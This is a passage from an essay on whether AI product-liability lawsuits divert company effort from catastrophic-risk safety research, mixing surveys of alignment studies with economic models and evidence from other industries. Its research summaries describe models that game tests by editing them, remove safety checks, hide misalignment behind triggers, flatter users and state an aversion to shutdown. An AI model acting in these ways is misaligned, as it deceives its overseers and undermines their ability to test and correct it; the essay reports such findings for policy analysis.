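Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to look for the cause inside the model. One feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. They propose that a model learns many characters from its initial training text, and that training on wrong advice makes an unpleasant character more likely, which also makes the other things that character would say more likely. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models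 and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously aligned models.

So a company that keeps wrong medical answers out of its training data, perhaps because it fears lawsuits, also removes a possible cause of much wider misbehaviour. But misalignment appeared only when a large share of the examples were wrong, a quarter for health and three quarters for code. Mistakes made by real people had much less effect. When Wang and colleagues used vulnerable code from public repositories and poor answers to maths questions, misalignment was below 1% in every model that still wrote coherently. The experiments show that serious faults in training data can cause wider misbehaviour, but not that removing the last few errors from a fairly good model makes disaster less likely.

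Good behaviour can spread too. Training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misaligned answers from the model trained on insecure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), narrow training on good behaviour reduced harmful answers even in categories left out of the training.

Safe behaviour may generalize less easily in agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. The experiments in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) used a simulated drone and a language model working with customer records. The systems learned to copy a safe teacher and an unsafe one equally well on the tasks they practised, but what they learned from the safe teacher transferred much less well to new tasks, partly because the safe way to do a task depends on the task.

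### Cheating on training tasks

A model can earn a high training score by exploiting a flaw in how the score works, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might edit the tests that check a program instead of writing a program that works. Customers of coding assistants dislike this for commercial reasons, so preventing it counts as product work.

Wang and colleagues compared two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that had been trained on the same programming tasks. One had a weak grader that didn't detect when tests had been edited, and by the end of training it cheated about 80% of the time. The other had a stricter grader and almost never cheated. Both scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but the cheating copy was more likely to state an answer that it could only have got from a tool it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that stood in the way of its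 task. The main test therefore missed a kind of sabotage of oversight that is close to what people fear from loss of control.

In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied cheating by models under conditions closer to the company's real training. Dubiński and colleagues report that the models that learned to cheat became more broadly misaligned. The Anthropic researchers then tried ordinary safety training on chat conversations. Misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents.

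Telling the models during training that cheating was allowed worked better. It cut the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, probably because cheating that is allowed no longer fits a dishonest character. Anthropic has begun to use the method on its Claude models. The method is meant to keep cheating from spreading into wider misalignment, so the company has to deal with the cheating itself separately.

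Preventing cheating weakens the fourth step more than other work on visible faults does, because it both improves the product and removes a cause of sabotage. However, the evidence comes from two companies testing their own models.

### Faults that training hides

Dubiński and colleagues asked whether the usual remedies for emergent misalignment remove it or only hide it. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80% were harmless and 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user wrote about being bored on a fishing trip.

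Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data produced a stronger result. When code made up 20% of the mix, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned under standard testing, but 22.3% were misaligned when an instruction told the model to format its answers like Python code. The misaligned answers were as broadly malicious as those in the original experiments and had nothing to do with programming.

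A developer who found a misaligned model would probably train it further on good examples, so the researchers tried that too. After 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, the model trained on insecure code appeared aligned on standard tests. With the coding instruction, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about one in 240. That rate is very low, and the researchers knew which trigger to try. A company that did not know what had gone wrong in its training data would have to guess the trigger.

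Permission to cheat has a similar weakness. In some of the experiments, the wording that granted permission during training later triggered misalignment, and so did instructions with the opposite meaning. The effect was smaller when the model trained on answers it had written itself or on answers that included their reasoning, both closer to Anthropic's method. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a later benchmark paper, also describes the known remedies as reducing emergent misalignment without eliminating it.

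Even careful filtering of training data may not prevent a model from learning harmful behavior. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on records of agents doing harmless tasks. The model then leaked information in 11.0% of trials when the records came from a Claude model and 15.5% when they came from a Gemini model, compared with a baseline of 4.6%. Blackmail rates stayed near zero.

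These results support the fourth step in one respect. Liability for product harms makes a company pay for faults that users encounter, so the company has little legal reason to keep looking once ordinary tests find no faults. But some triggers are common. Many customers use chatbots for programming, for example, and would encounter a fault triggered by code fairly quickly.

### Training on human feedback

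In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is trained to give answers the second rates highly. Researchers developed this method partly to make AI systems do what people intend, and it is now a standard way to make chatbots pleasant and useful. Trout describes later work as mostly small improvements to an established method, and notes that many experts doubt such improvements will be enough for much more capable systems.

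Training models to give answers people like has succeeded as a product technique, which makes it hard to tell how much safety it adds. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) scored 26 chat models for general ability on 12 standard tests, then checked how closely their safety scores followed. Two measures of whether people like a model's answers had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with general ability. For comparison, ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By these measures, a company could appear to make progress on alignment just by training a bigger model.

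The study compared different models from 2024, so it can't show what feedback training does to any one of them. Anthropic's result is more direct, because chat training fixed the chat behaviour but left much of the agents' misbehaviour in place. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that current safety training concentrates on short exchanges and puts little pressure on how a model behaves over a long task.

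The strongest contrary evidence is in *SIGMA* (2026), which trained a model only on single exchanges about difficult choices, using a written specification of how it should behave. When the model then worked as an agent, its average rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 79.1% to 3.8%, or to 9.0% with a variant that used reinforcement learning. A general set of curated safety examples reduced the rate to 27.2%. Training on conversations can therefore improve a model's behaviour as an agent, and it works best when designed for that purpose.

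Training a chatbot on human feedback can reduce severe failures, but a company that trains its chatbot to please customers has no particular reason to design the training for that purpose. The commercial version of the method may therefore not reduce severe failures, so it is unclear whether this kind of product work also reduces catastrophic risk.

### Flattery and users in distress

Training on human feedback also contributes to flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their preferences can reward agreement over truth. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) covers this episode.

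That paper also suggests that flattery and severe misbehaviour by agents share a cause, with flattery appearing in normal conditions and the misbehaviour under threat. This is speculation, but there is a little evidence for some connection. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which more human-feedback training could increase both flattery and a model's stated aversion to being shut down. If the training causes both, a company that changed it to reduce flattery might also reduce the stated aversion to shutdown.

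However, *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found in a direct test that fine-tuning a model to flatter did not make it more misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on bad advice did in Wang's experiments. The paper mainly argues that some of the misalignment models display in tests is a performance for the researchers. If so, a less flattering model would at least be easier to test for real dangers.

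Researchers also disagree about whether flattery goes away as models improve. Ren and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 flattered more, with a correlation between capability and resistance to flattery of −66.8%. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) later tested 17 models and found that larger scale strengthened resistance and alignment training weakened it. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. Most tests count how often a model changes its answer when a user objects, which doesn't separate the effect of the user's pressure from the model's initial confidence. A barely confident model will switch after a slight push, while a nearly certain one may not switch under strong pressure.

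Work on flattery modestly supports the fourth step so far, but the experiment isn't conclusive because it added a fault instead of removing one.

There is less evidence about users in distress. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained, for internal use, to answer every request. It scored 7% on their misalignment test. About half of the misaligned answers recommended suicide to a user who had asked an innocent question about a problem in their life. Nobody had trained the model to do that, and the researchers think the behaviour came from its training to comply with everything. Further training on harmless human-written data as much as tripled the model's misalignment score, but nearly all the bad answers stayed in the same few areas.

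In that model, a general training choice led to a terrible product harm without causing general misbehaviour. Teaching a chatbot to notice despair and suggest help probably does nothing to prevent sabotage or escape, but it may do more to prevent misuse. The complaint over the Florida State University shooting alleges that OpenAI's system failed to recognise a dangerous user, and a system that could recognise someone planning a shooting might also recognise someone planning a larger attack. Nobody has shown how far that skill transfers, so this work doesn't settle the fourth step.

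### False answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain false answers statistically. In the first stage of training, a model learns from a huge body of text, but it can't work out some facts, such as birthdays, from patterns in that text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong after this stage. It would make errors even if the text were error-free.

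Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage that by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points, and any guess that might be right scores higher on average than admitting doubt. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same 30% guess would average 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4 points, and "I don't know" would score higher. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main tests rescored, because adding a few more tests for false answers would not outweigh all the others.

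Much of the progress in reducing false answers would come anyway as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues found that scores on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2% with general ability. A more capable model makes fewer random mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it. This sort of accuracy work therefore seems to do little to reduce catastrophic risk.

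Work on getting models to admit uncertainty is more promising. On one measure, calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy, so improving it is a separate task. People who supervise a powerful system would benefit from knowing when it is unsure.

Yet a model that avoids inventing facts can still deceive. OpenAI's copy of o3-mini that cheated became more deceptive about its tools, but it didn't invent more facts about events it had no information about. A company that tracked only invented facts would have missed the change.

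*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment that connects honesty with wider behaviour. Researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. They then adjusted the model's internal activity in the direction associated with honesty. One method raised the honesty score to 79.4% and lowered the misaligned rate to 24.2%, while another raised honesty to 74.6% and lowered the misaligned rate to 20.8%. Both honesty scores were well above the original 56.3%, but the adjustments removed at most about half of the misaligned answers. Honesty work therefore weakens the fourth step somewhat, but a company doesn't need to do it to stop its chatbot from getting birthdays wrong.

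### Measures outside the model

An age check changes who can use a chatbot, and a disclaimer changes what a reader can reasonably believe, which helped OpenAI defend against Mark Walters's lawsuit. Neither changes what the model can do, so an age check would not stop an AI agent from breaking out of a test. Both measures support the fourth step almost completely, and they are among the cheapest responses to a lawsuit.

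Filters on a model's output can do more to reduce catastrophic risk, at least from misuse. The methods used to block instructions for self-harm can also block instructions for making a pathogen, but the company has to build and test the pathogen filter separately, and a lawsuit over self-harm gives it little reason to do so.

Filters help much less with agents. Li and Zhao (2026) point out in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that the harm in a chatbot's answer is in the text, whereas the harm in an agent's action depends on what the user authorised. The same command to delete a customer's records is fine if the customer asked for it and very harmful if not. They argue that training a model to refuse unsafe requests therefore makes agents less useful without making them safe, and conclude that developers cannot build safe action into the model itself.

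That is a position paper, and *SIGMA*'s results are hard to reconcile with its strongest claim. If Li and Zhao are even partly right, though, limits on what an agent may do are the external measures most likely to reduce catastrophic risk as well as product harms. A system that makes an agent get approval before it deletes records or opens an outside connection protects the customer's database, and it would also slow down an agent that had escaped from a test. A company is more likely to build such a system after a customer sues over lost records than after somebody sues over a false statement.

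## Why charging for a risk does not by itself fund research on it

A company can lower its expected legal costs by taking precautions, such as monitoring its AI agents or delaying the release of a dangerous model. A precaution reduces only that company's risk, and only while the company keeps it up. Research produces knowledge that other companies can use without paying, so even the strict liability that Weil favours rewards the company for only part of the research's benefit. Research can also make a company easier to sue, because the findings may show that the company knew about a danger.

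### Five developers and one discovery

Suppose five developers like the one in the worked example each have an expected harm from catastrophe of $20 billion a year. One of them pays for research that lets all five cut their risk by a tenth. Society gains $10 billion a year, but the company that paid gains at most $2 billion, even if courts always held it responsible and could collect every dollar. The other $8 billion comes from catastrophes that its rivals would have caused, for which it would not have been liable.

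A research programme costing $3 billion a year is therefore worth doing, but no company would pay for it alone. Under the original example's limits (a 50% chance of being held responsible and $500 billion in assets), the research saves each company $25 million a year, or $125 million for all five. The table shows whether these savings would cover the cost of the research at four prices, all low enough for society to gain.

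| Yearly cost of the research | One company pays, courts collect in full | Five share the cost, courts collect in full | One company pays, with the limits | Five share the cost, with the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $100 million | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| $1 billion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| $3 billion | No | Yes | No | No |

A "yes" for one company does not guarantee that any company pays. If courts collect in full, a company that funds the $1 billion programme comes out $1 billion ahead, but it would be $2 billion ahead if a rival funded it instead. Suppose the five decide separately, and let p be the probability that any one of them pays. In billions of dollars, a company's expected gains are

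Gain from paying = 2 − 1 = 1

Gain from waiting = 2 × (1 − (1 − p)⁴)

The two are equal when (1 − p)⁴ is 0.5, which makes p about 16%. The chance that none of the five pays is then (1 − p)⁵, or about 42%, and the chance that two or more pay for the same discovery is 18%. Real companies could negotiate, or learn that one of them always pays, so the 42% only illustrates how research can go unfunded when each company waits for another to pay.

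Liability does help by reducing the number of parties who have to cooperate, as Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. Without it, the people with most reason to pay for the research are the risk's potential victims, who are too numerous to organise a collection. Liability gives a handful of developers a reason to share the cost. But together they will pay no more than the research saves them, which under the limits in the example is $125 million for research worth $10 billion.

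### How much research would be efficient

Companies also have to choose how much to spend. The economist Paul Samuelson set out the general condition for a public good. Spending is efficient when the benefits of the last dollar, added up over everyone who receives them, equal the cost of that dollar:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

MB is each party's marginal benefit (the benefit from one more unit), and MC is the marginal cost. A company deciding alone counts only its own marginal benefit.

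Suppose that spending x billion dollars a year on shared research cuts the expected harm from each of five developers by 2√x billion dollars, and that courts make each developer pay in full for the harm it causes. One developer gains 1/√x dollars from the last dollar spent, so it stops at $1 billion, where that gain falls to $1. The five together gain 5/√x dollars, so the efficient budget is $25 billion. Spending $1 billion cuts each developer's expected harm by a tenth, and spending $25 billion cuts it by half.

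Once any company has spent the $1 billion, no other company would gain by adding more. A sixth developer would raise the efficient budget to $36 billion but leave private spending at $1 billion. The square root is just a convenient way to represent diminishing returns. A different curve would change the size of the gap, but private spending would still fall short of the efficient budget as long as more money could reduce the risk further.

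### What a company can keep to itself

These figures assume that every discovery reaches all five companies. Weil makes the same assumption about alignment research, and it fits general training methods well. Anthropic's method of permitting cheating during training takes one sentence to explain, and a researcher who moves to a rival is unlikely to forget it. Warnings also spread easily. Once one laboratory has shown that training a model on bad advice can make it misbehave in many other situations, the others know to check for this.

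Other safety work is useful mainly to the company that does it. A test of whether one model can help make a pathogen shows little about a rival's model, and a filter adjusted to one model's output may work badly on another's. Because the company keeps nearly all the benefit, if it does too little of this work, the reason is that its assets are limited or that responsibility is hard to prove. Other companies can still adopt the method behind a test, even though the result is of little use to them.

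A company could try to keep a general method secret. If courts collected in full, a method that cut its risk by a tenth would save it $2 billion a year. Its rivals would still have to pay that amount, which gives the company a good reason not to publish. Society would then gain $2 billion from the research instead of $10 billion.

A patent is better in principle, because the owner publishes the method and charges others to use it. If the company behind the $3 billion programme could charge each of its four rivals $500 million, it would receive $2 billion in fees on top of its own $2 billion saving, which is more than the programme cost. But with the limits in the example, a rival would pay no more than $25 million, since that is all the method would save it. Patents can therefore fund safety research only if liability already makes safety valuable to the buyers. An owner would also struggle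 to prove that a competitor had used its method, because companies train their models in private.

Cost is a further problem for small developers. Trout lists the large upfront cost of safety research, alongside spillovers, as a reason AI companies do too little of it. A study costs the same whether a company applies the result to one model or fifty, so a developer with a tenth of a rival's business pays as much as the rival for perhaps a tenth of the saving.

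Companies can benefit from safety research even if rivals copy it. Publishing it may attract researchers who want to do that kind of work and persuade customers that the company is careful, and a rival does not gain that reputation by copying the method. These benefits probably explain why companies publish safety research. If courts collected damages in full, the $3 billion programme would need only $1 billion of such benefits to pay for itself. With the limits on what courts can collect, it would need almost the whole $3 billion.

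Companies also gain reputation from the research that outsiders notice and understand. Expert job candidates may be able to judge whether a project reduces catastrophic risk, but most customers can't, and most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are not customers.

A developer would also benefit from making its rivals safer, because a disaster at one company could bring a backlash against them all. Suppose a catastrophe at any rival would cost the developer $100 billion in lost business. If the research cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe at each of four rivals from 0.1% to 0.09%, it would save the developer $40 million a year. That is more than the $25 million the developer saves on its own legal costs, but only a small part of the cost of a billion-dollar programme.

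### When research becomes evidence

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, concluded that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to find out how dangerous their activities are. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it will do $100 million of harm unless the company spends $20 million on a new design. Without knowing whether the product is dangerous, the company will keep the old design, because the expected harm is only $10 million. If a study reveals the answer, the company can pay for the new design only if the product is dangerous, at an average cost of $2 million. The study is therefore worth $8 million to society. Under strict liability, the company must always pay for the harm, so the study is worth the same amount to the company, which will buy it if it costs less than that.

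Under negligence, a company's incentive to research a risk depends on what courts count as careless. If courts ask only whether the company acted reasonably given what it knew, ignorance is a defence. If they also ask what it should have found out, the company has a reason to do the research a court would expect. When the company hasn't done that research, though, the court has to guess what it would have shown.

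The law professor Wendy Wagner objects that Shavell's result for strict liability assumes victims can prove their case without the company's help. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), she considers people who develop cancer or another illness decades after exposure to a chemical. To sue, they need scientific research showing that the chemical can cause the illness. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, and if it has not done any, often nobody has.

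Suppose, in line with her objection, that victims win only 10% of the time when no study exists but always win if they can use the company's own study. Without a study, the company's expected legal cost is $1 million. With one, it has to pay for the new design whenever the product is dangerous, at an expected cost of $2 million. Even a free study would leave the company $1 million worse off, although it would be worth $8 million to society. In this example, the company gains from a free study only if victims would win more than 20% of the time without it.

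Wagner separates questions that science cannot answer from those that nobody has paid to answer. As an example of the first kind, she quotes an estimate that researchers would have to feed a chemical to three million animals, and compare them with three million others, to show with 95% confidence that it causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. But one or two laboratory tests can give a rough idea of whether a chemical is a serious hazard. Wagner argues that courts make victims bear the cost of both kinds of ignorance, even though the manufacturer could have prevented the second kind.

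Wagner's main evidence is a 1984 survey by the US National Research Council, which found no toxicity information for about 80% of some 48,500 largely unregulated chemicals on the market. The share was 25% for drug ingredients and 38% for pesticide ingredients, which regulators often require companies to test. This suggests that requiring tests produces more research than the threat of lawsuits does. It doesn't show that lawsuits discourage research, because manufacturers had other reasons not to test and might have tested just as little without the threat. Wagner herself mentions that customers don't pay extra for tested chemicals and that competitors can use the results for free.

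Companies that do test get uncertain protection. Some American courts accept a "state-of-the-art" defence, which excuses a manufacturer if the best science of the time could not have revealed the danger. Other courts reject it, and plaintiffs often have some choice about where to sue. If a jury decides that the testing fell slightly short of the standard, the company loses the defence and the plaintiff can use any bad results against it. Wagner (2004) argues that when the stakes are high, companies not only avoid doing research but also spend money on discrediting public research.

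The best evidence that public information leads to lawsuits comes from medical devices. The American regulator collects reports of injuries and malfunctions and normally publishes them in a searchable database, which plaintiffs' lawyers use to find cases. But between 1999 and 2019 it also ran a little-known system that kept 5.8 million reports on about 100 kinds of device out of public view. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that public reports made a lawsuit more likely, while hidden ones did not. The result held when they left out the 12 kinds of device that first entered the system, whose faults lawyers might already have known about. The study covers reports of past harm rather than research, but a company deciding whether to write down an unwelcome finding faces a similar risk.

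### How far this applies to AI

Wagner limits her argument to harms that take a long time to appear and have many possible causes. Most AI lawsuits so far do not involve such harms. A defamation victim has the text of the false statement and doesn't need the company's research to prove where it came from. Research can also help the defence, as OpenAI's work on hallucinations did when Mark Walters sued the company for defamation.

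Her argument fits gradual harm to users' mental health much better. In court filings that became public in November 2025, school districts suing Meta and other social media companies allege that Meta stopped a 2020 study, Project Mercury, after people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that it had spent more than a decade listening to parents and making changes to protect teenagers.

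That dispute doesn't show whether Meta was worried about lawsuits or about its reputation. The District of Columbia's case against the company bears more directly on liability. In October 2025 a judge there found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about teenagers' mental health to reduce the company's legal exposure. Meta called the advice routine and said that nobody had deleted any findings. The judge was deciding whether Meta could keep the advice confidential and did not rule on whether its products had harmed anyone.

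After a catastrophe, victims could rely more on outside investigators and less on the company's own research, but that research could still make the company easier to blame. Suppose it cuts the yearly chance of the $20 trillion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.09%, but its records raise the chance of a court holding the company responsible from 50% to 75%. The company's expected legal cost then rises from $250 million to $337.5 million a year, although the catastrophe is less likely. The research lowers that cost only if the chance of being held responsible stays below about 56%.

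These problems could also lead product liability to reduce catastrophic-risk research without any competition for staff or computing power. A company facing suits over its chatbot might tell all its employees to be careful about what they write down, including those who study whether its models could escape control. Researchers who can't record a suspicion freely are less likely to investigate it. The allegations about Meta make this plausible, but they concern harm from an existing product and do not show that the advice affected research on anything else.

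### Liability and research in other industries

Studies of other industries show that liability can raise or lower the amount of research, and can also change its direction. These studies mostly measure total research and development, patents or new products, so an increase may include little work on safety.

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied large American manufacturers and found that low and moderate liability costs were associated with more R&D, and very high costs with less. For the average company, these costs raised R&D spending relative to the size of the business by 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were trying to make safer products. But the study compares different companies in the 1980s, and an industry that invents many new products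 may also attract many lawsuits, so liability may not have caused all of the difference.

Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have a cleaner comparison, between states that limited what patients could recover from doctors in malpractice cases and states that did not. According to Crotti's *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (2016), medical device patents fell by 14% in the states with limits. The drop was especially clear in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics. A doctor at risk of being sued will pay for a device that prevents injuries, so weaker liability reduces the demand for new ones. This finding concerns the amount of research, but the explanation implies that the missing devices were mostly ones that reduced risk.

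Liability can also drive companies out of a market. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. DuPont and other large suppliers earned little from implants, and many stopped selling to implant makers. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, found that patents for other kinds of implant, such as heart valves, fell by 36% relative to other medical devices. They estimated that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. The suppliers' own polymer research did not decline, even at DuPont. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patents began to recover four or five years later.

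The study is about the amount of research in a risky field, and Galasso and Luo suggest that the same could happen in AI, where large suppliers serve many small start-ups that might go bankrupt. Safety research would be most at risk where someone with little to gain could be sued over somebody else's model. Outside evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities are in this position. Anthropic has promised to compensate some of them without an upper limit, which makes sense because a small organisation might otherwise refuse the work.

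Suing the manufacturer itself has a milder effect. In a 2024 study, Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. During major litigation, which lasted seven years on average, the company being sued was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the same category. Other companies in that category also slowed down, but half as much. New products returned to their earlier rate by about the second year after the litigation ended.

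Part of the delay seems to come from companies' fear that their research will be used as evidence against them. A redesigned product can suggest that the original was defective, so lawyers advise companies to be cautious about redesigning during a case. People in the industry told the researchers that companies do worry about this. But patenting did not slow down, so the companies apparently kept inventing while they held back the products.

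The same study offers some of the best evidence on the diversion claim, and that evidence is against it. Companies sued over one kind of device did not introduce fewer devices of other kinds, even closely related ones, and they introduced slightly more in the rest of the same medical specialty. People in the industry told Galasso and Luo that large companies tend to assign staff and money by division, which would confine a lawsuit's effects to one part of the business. In the model of divided safety effort, this corresponds to a g close to zero. A lawsuit's effects may spread more widely within an AI developer, because its teams share computing power and often work on the same model.

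Litigation also appeared to shift research towards safety. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the reported problems with devices that companies introduced during and after a case, and more of the companies' patents concerned safety. The researchers did not know how many patients used each device, so they could measure how serious the reported problems were but not how often they happened.

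Research can move towards safety without a lawsuit. In late 2009, the news media widely covered cases in which CT scanners, a kind of X-ray machine, had given patients too much radiation. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, found that companies responded by developing more ways to control the dose, and that the number of new products also rose. They attribute this to a change in how dangerous people thought the machines were, not to a change in liability. Hospitals could see the risk and choose a safer scanner.

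AI customers could put similar pressure on developers after an accident like the break-in at Hugging Face, if they believed the next one might affect them. They would have less reason to do so for a danger that falls mainly on outsiders. The scanner companies also knew what to fix, because the accidents had shown that the dose was too high. An AI developer might learn from a break-in to isolate its tests better but still not know how to stop a more capable model from trying to escape.

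## Where AI companies' safety work has gone

OpenAI promised parental controls for ChatGPT one week after Matt and Maria Raine sued it over their son's death. If lawsuits push companies to work on product harms, the effect should be easiest to see in changes like this one. It is much harder to find out whether the people and computing power used for such changes came from catastrophic-risk research.

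### Changes that followed lawsuits

The Raines sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. The same day, the company published a post admitting that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations, and on 2 September it promised parental controls within a month. It released them on 29 September. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive a warning if the system detects signs of acute distress. On 16 September OpenAI announced that it would estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT, and it began doing so widely in January 2026.

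In October 2025 OpenAI also said that more than 170 clinicians had helped it update ChatGPT's model to respond better to people in distress. By the company's own figures, the share of unsatisfactory answers fell by 65% to 80%. OpenAI added emotional dependence on the chatbot to its standard tests for new models.

The best evidence that the lawsuit caused some of this is that the complaint asked the court to order age checks and parental controls, and OpenAI introduced both. But OpenAI had said three weeks before the suit that it was working on better ways to detect distress, and it faced other pressure in the same few weeks. On 5 September the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure, wrote to the company about deaths linked to chatbots. The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer-protection regulator, demanded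 information from OpenAI and six other companies on 11 September. Adam Raine's father testified in the Senate on the day OpenAI announced age prediction.

Much of that pressure came from publicity about cases like the Raine family's, so their lawsuit may have mattered even if OpenAI never expected to lose it. A company that fears bad press more than damages would respond the same way.

Character.AI also made changes soon after being sued. It announced new protections in October 2024, when the mother in Florida sued over her son's death, and a separate model for teenagers that December, days after two Texas families sued. Its biggest change came much later, in October 2025, when it said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters from 25 November. The company attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators, and did not mention the lawsuits.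 The lawsuits may still have contributed, since a defendant has good reason not to credit the people suing it, but so may a ban on AI companions for minors that two senators had proposed the day before.

Meta made similar changes without a lawsuit like the Raines'. In late August 2025 it said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm with teenagers. Reuters had published Meta's internal rules for chatbots two weeks earlier, and senators were demanding an explanation. Press and political pressure can therefore be enough to make a company add safeguards, at least those it can add quickly.

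None of this shows that catastrophic-risk research suffered. On 17 September 2025, the day after it announced age prediction, OpenAI published a study of models that secretly pursue their own aims, conducted with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The researchers must have begun the study well before the Raines sued, so its publication shows only that OpenAI did not drop it.

### What companies publish

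*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. Using keywords and then a language model, the researchers classed 1,178 of them as work on safety or reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

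Most of the companies' safety papers were about alignment or about testing and evaluating models, and the share on these topics grew over time. Few dealt with what happens after a product is released. Research on ethics and bias was by then done mostly by academics.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative-AI papers for words linked to particular risks of products in use. The table shows some of the results, with each paper divided among institutions by their share of its authors. The last two columns adjust for the universities' larger output.

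| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including false answers and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

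Copyright has led to the most lawsuits and the largest settlement, but companies published only two papers on it. No company or university paper dealt with addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them, which are central to the suits over teenagers' deaths. Companies published relatively more than universities on accuracy, and inaccuracy is the product harm customers are most likely to notice. This fits Trout's view that the market already rewards companies for fixing hallucinations.

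These findings count against the claim that lawsuits pull research away from alignment, because up to early 2025 companies were publishing less and less about the harms people sue over. However, the data end five months before the Raines sued, so they don't cover how companies responded to the larger number of suits that followed.

The alignment category is also broader than catastrophic-risk research. Strauss and colleagues include work on deception and power-seeking, but also work that makes a chatbot "functional, helpful, and harmless". A company that trained its chatbot to be more polite could add to the alignment count without addressing catastrophic risk.

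Publications are a poor guide to spending. Suppose a company has 100 people on product safety who publish five papers a year, and 20 people on catastrophic risk who publish 20. Catastrophic risk would account for four-fifths of its safety papers but only a sixth of its safety staff. A gap like this is likely, because building an age check or answering complaints seldom produces a paper. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection, although chatbot companies rely heavily on both.

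Liability could widen the gap between the safety work companies do and what they publish. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies keep data about their products private partly because they fear lawsuits, since the records might reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation. A lawsuit could then lead a company to do more work on a product harm but publish less about it, and a count of publications would not show the shift toward product safety.

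### Which catastrophic-risk research companies choose

An older count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, included only work relevant to large-scale accidents or misuse. Their count therefore shows which kinds of catastrophic-risk research the companies preferred, but not how they divided their effort between catastrophes and product harms.

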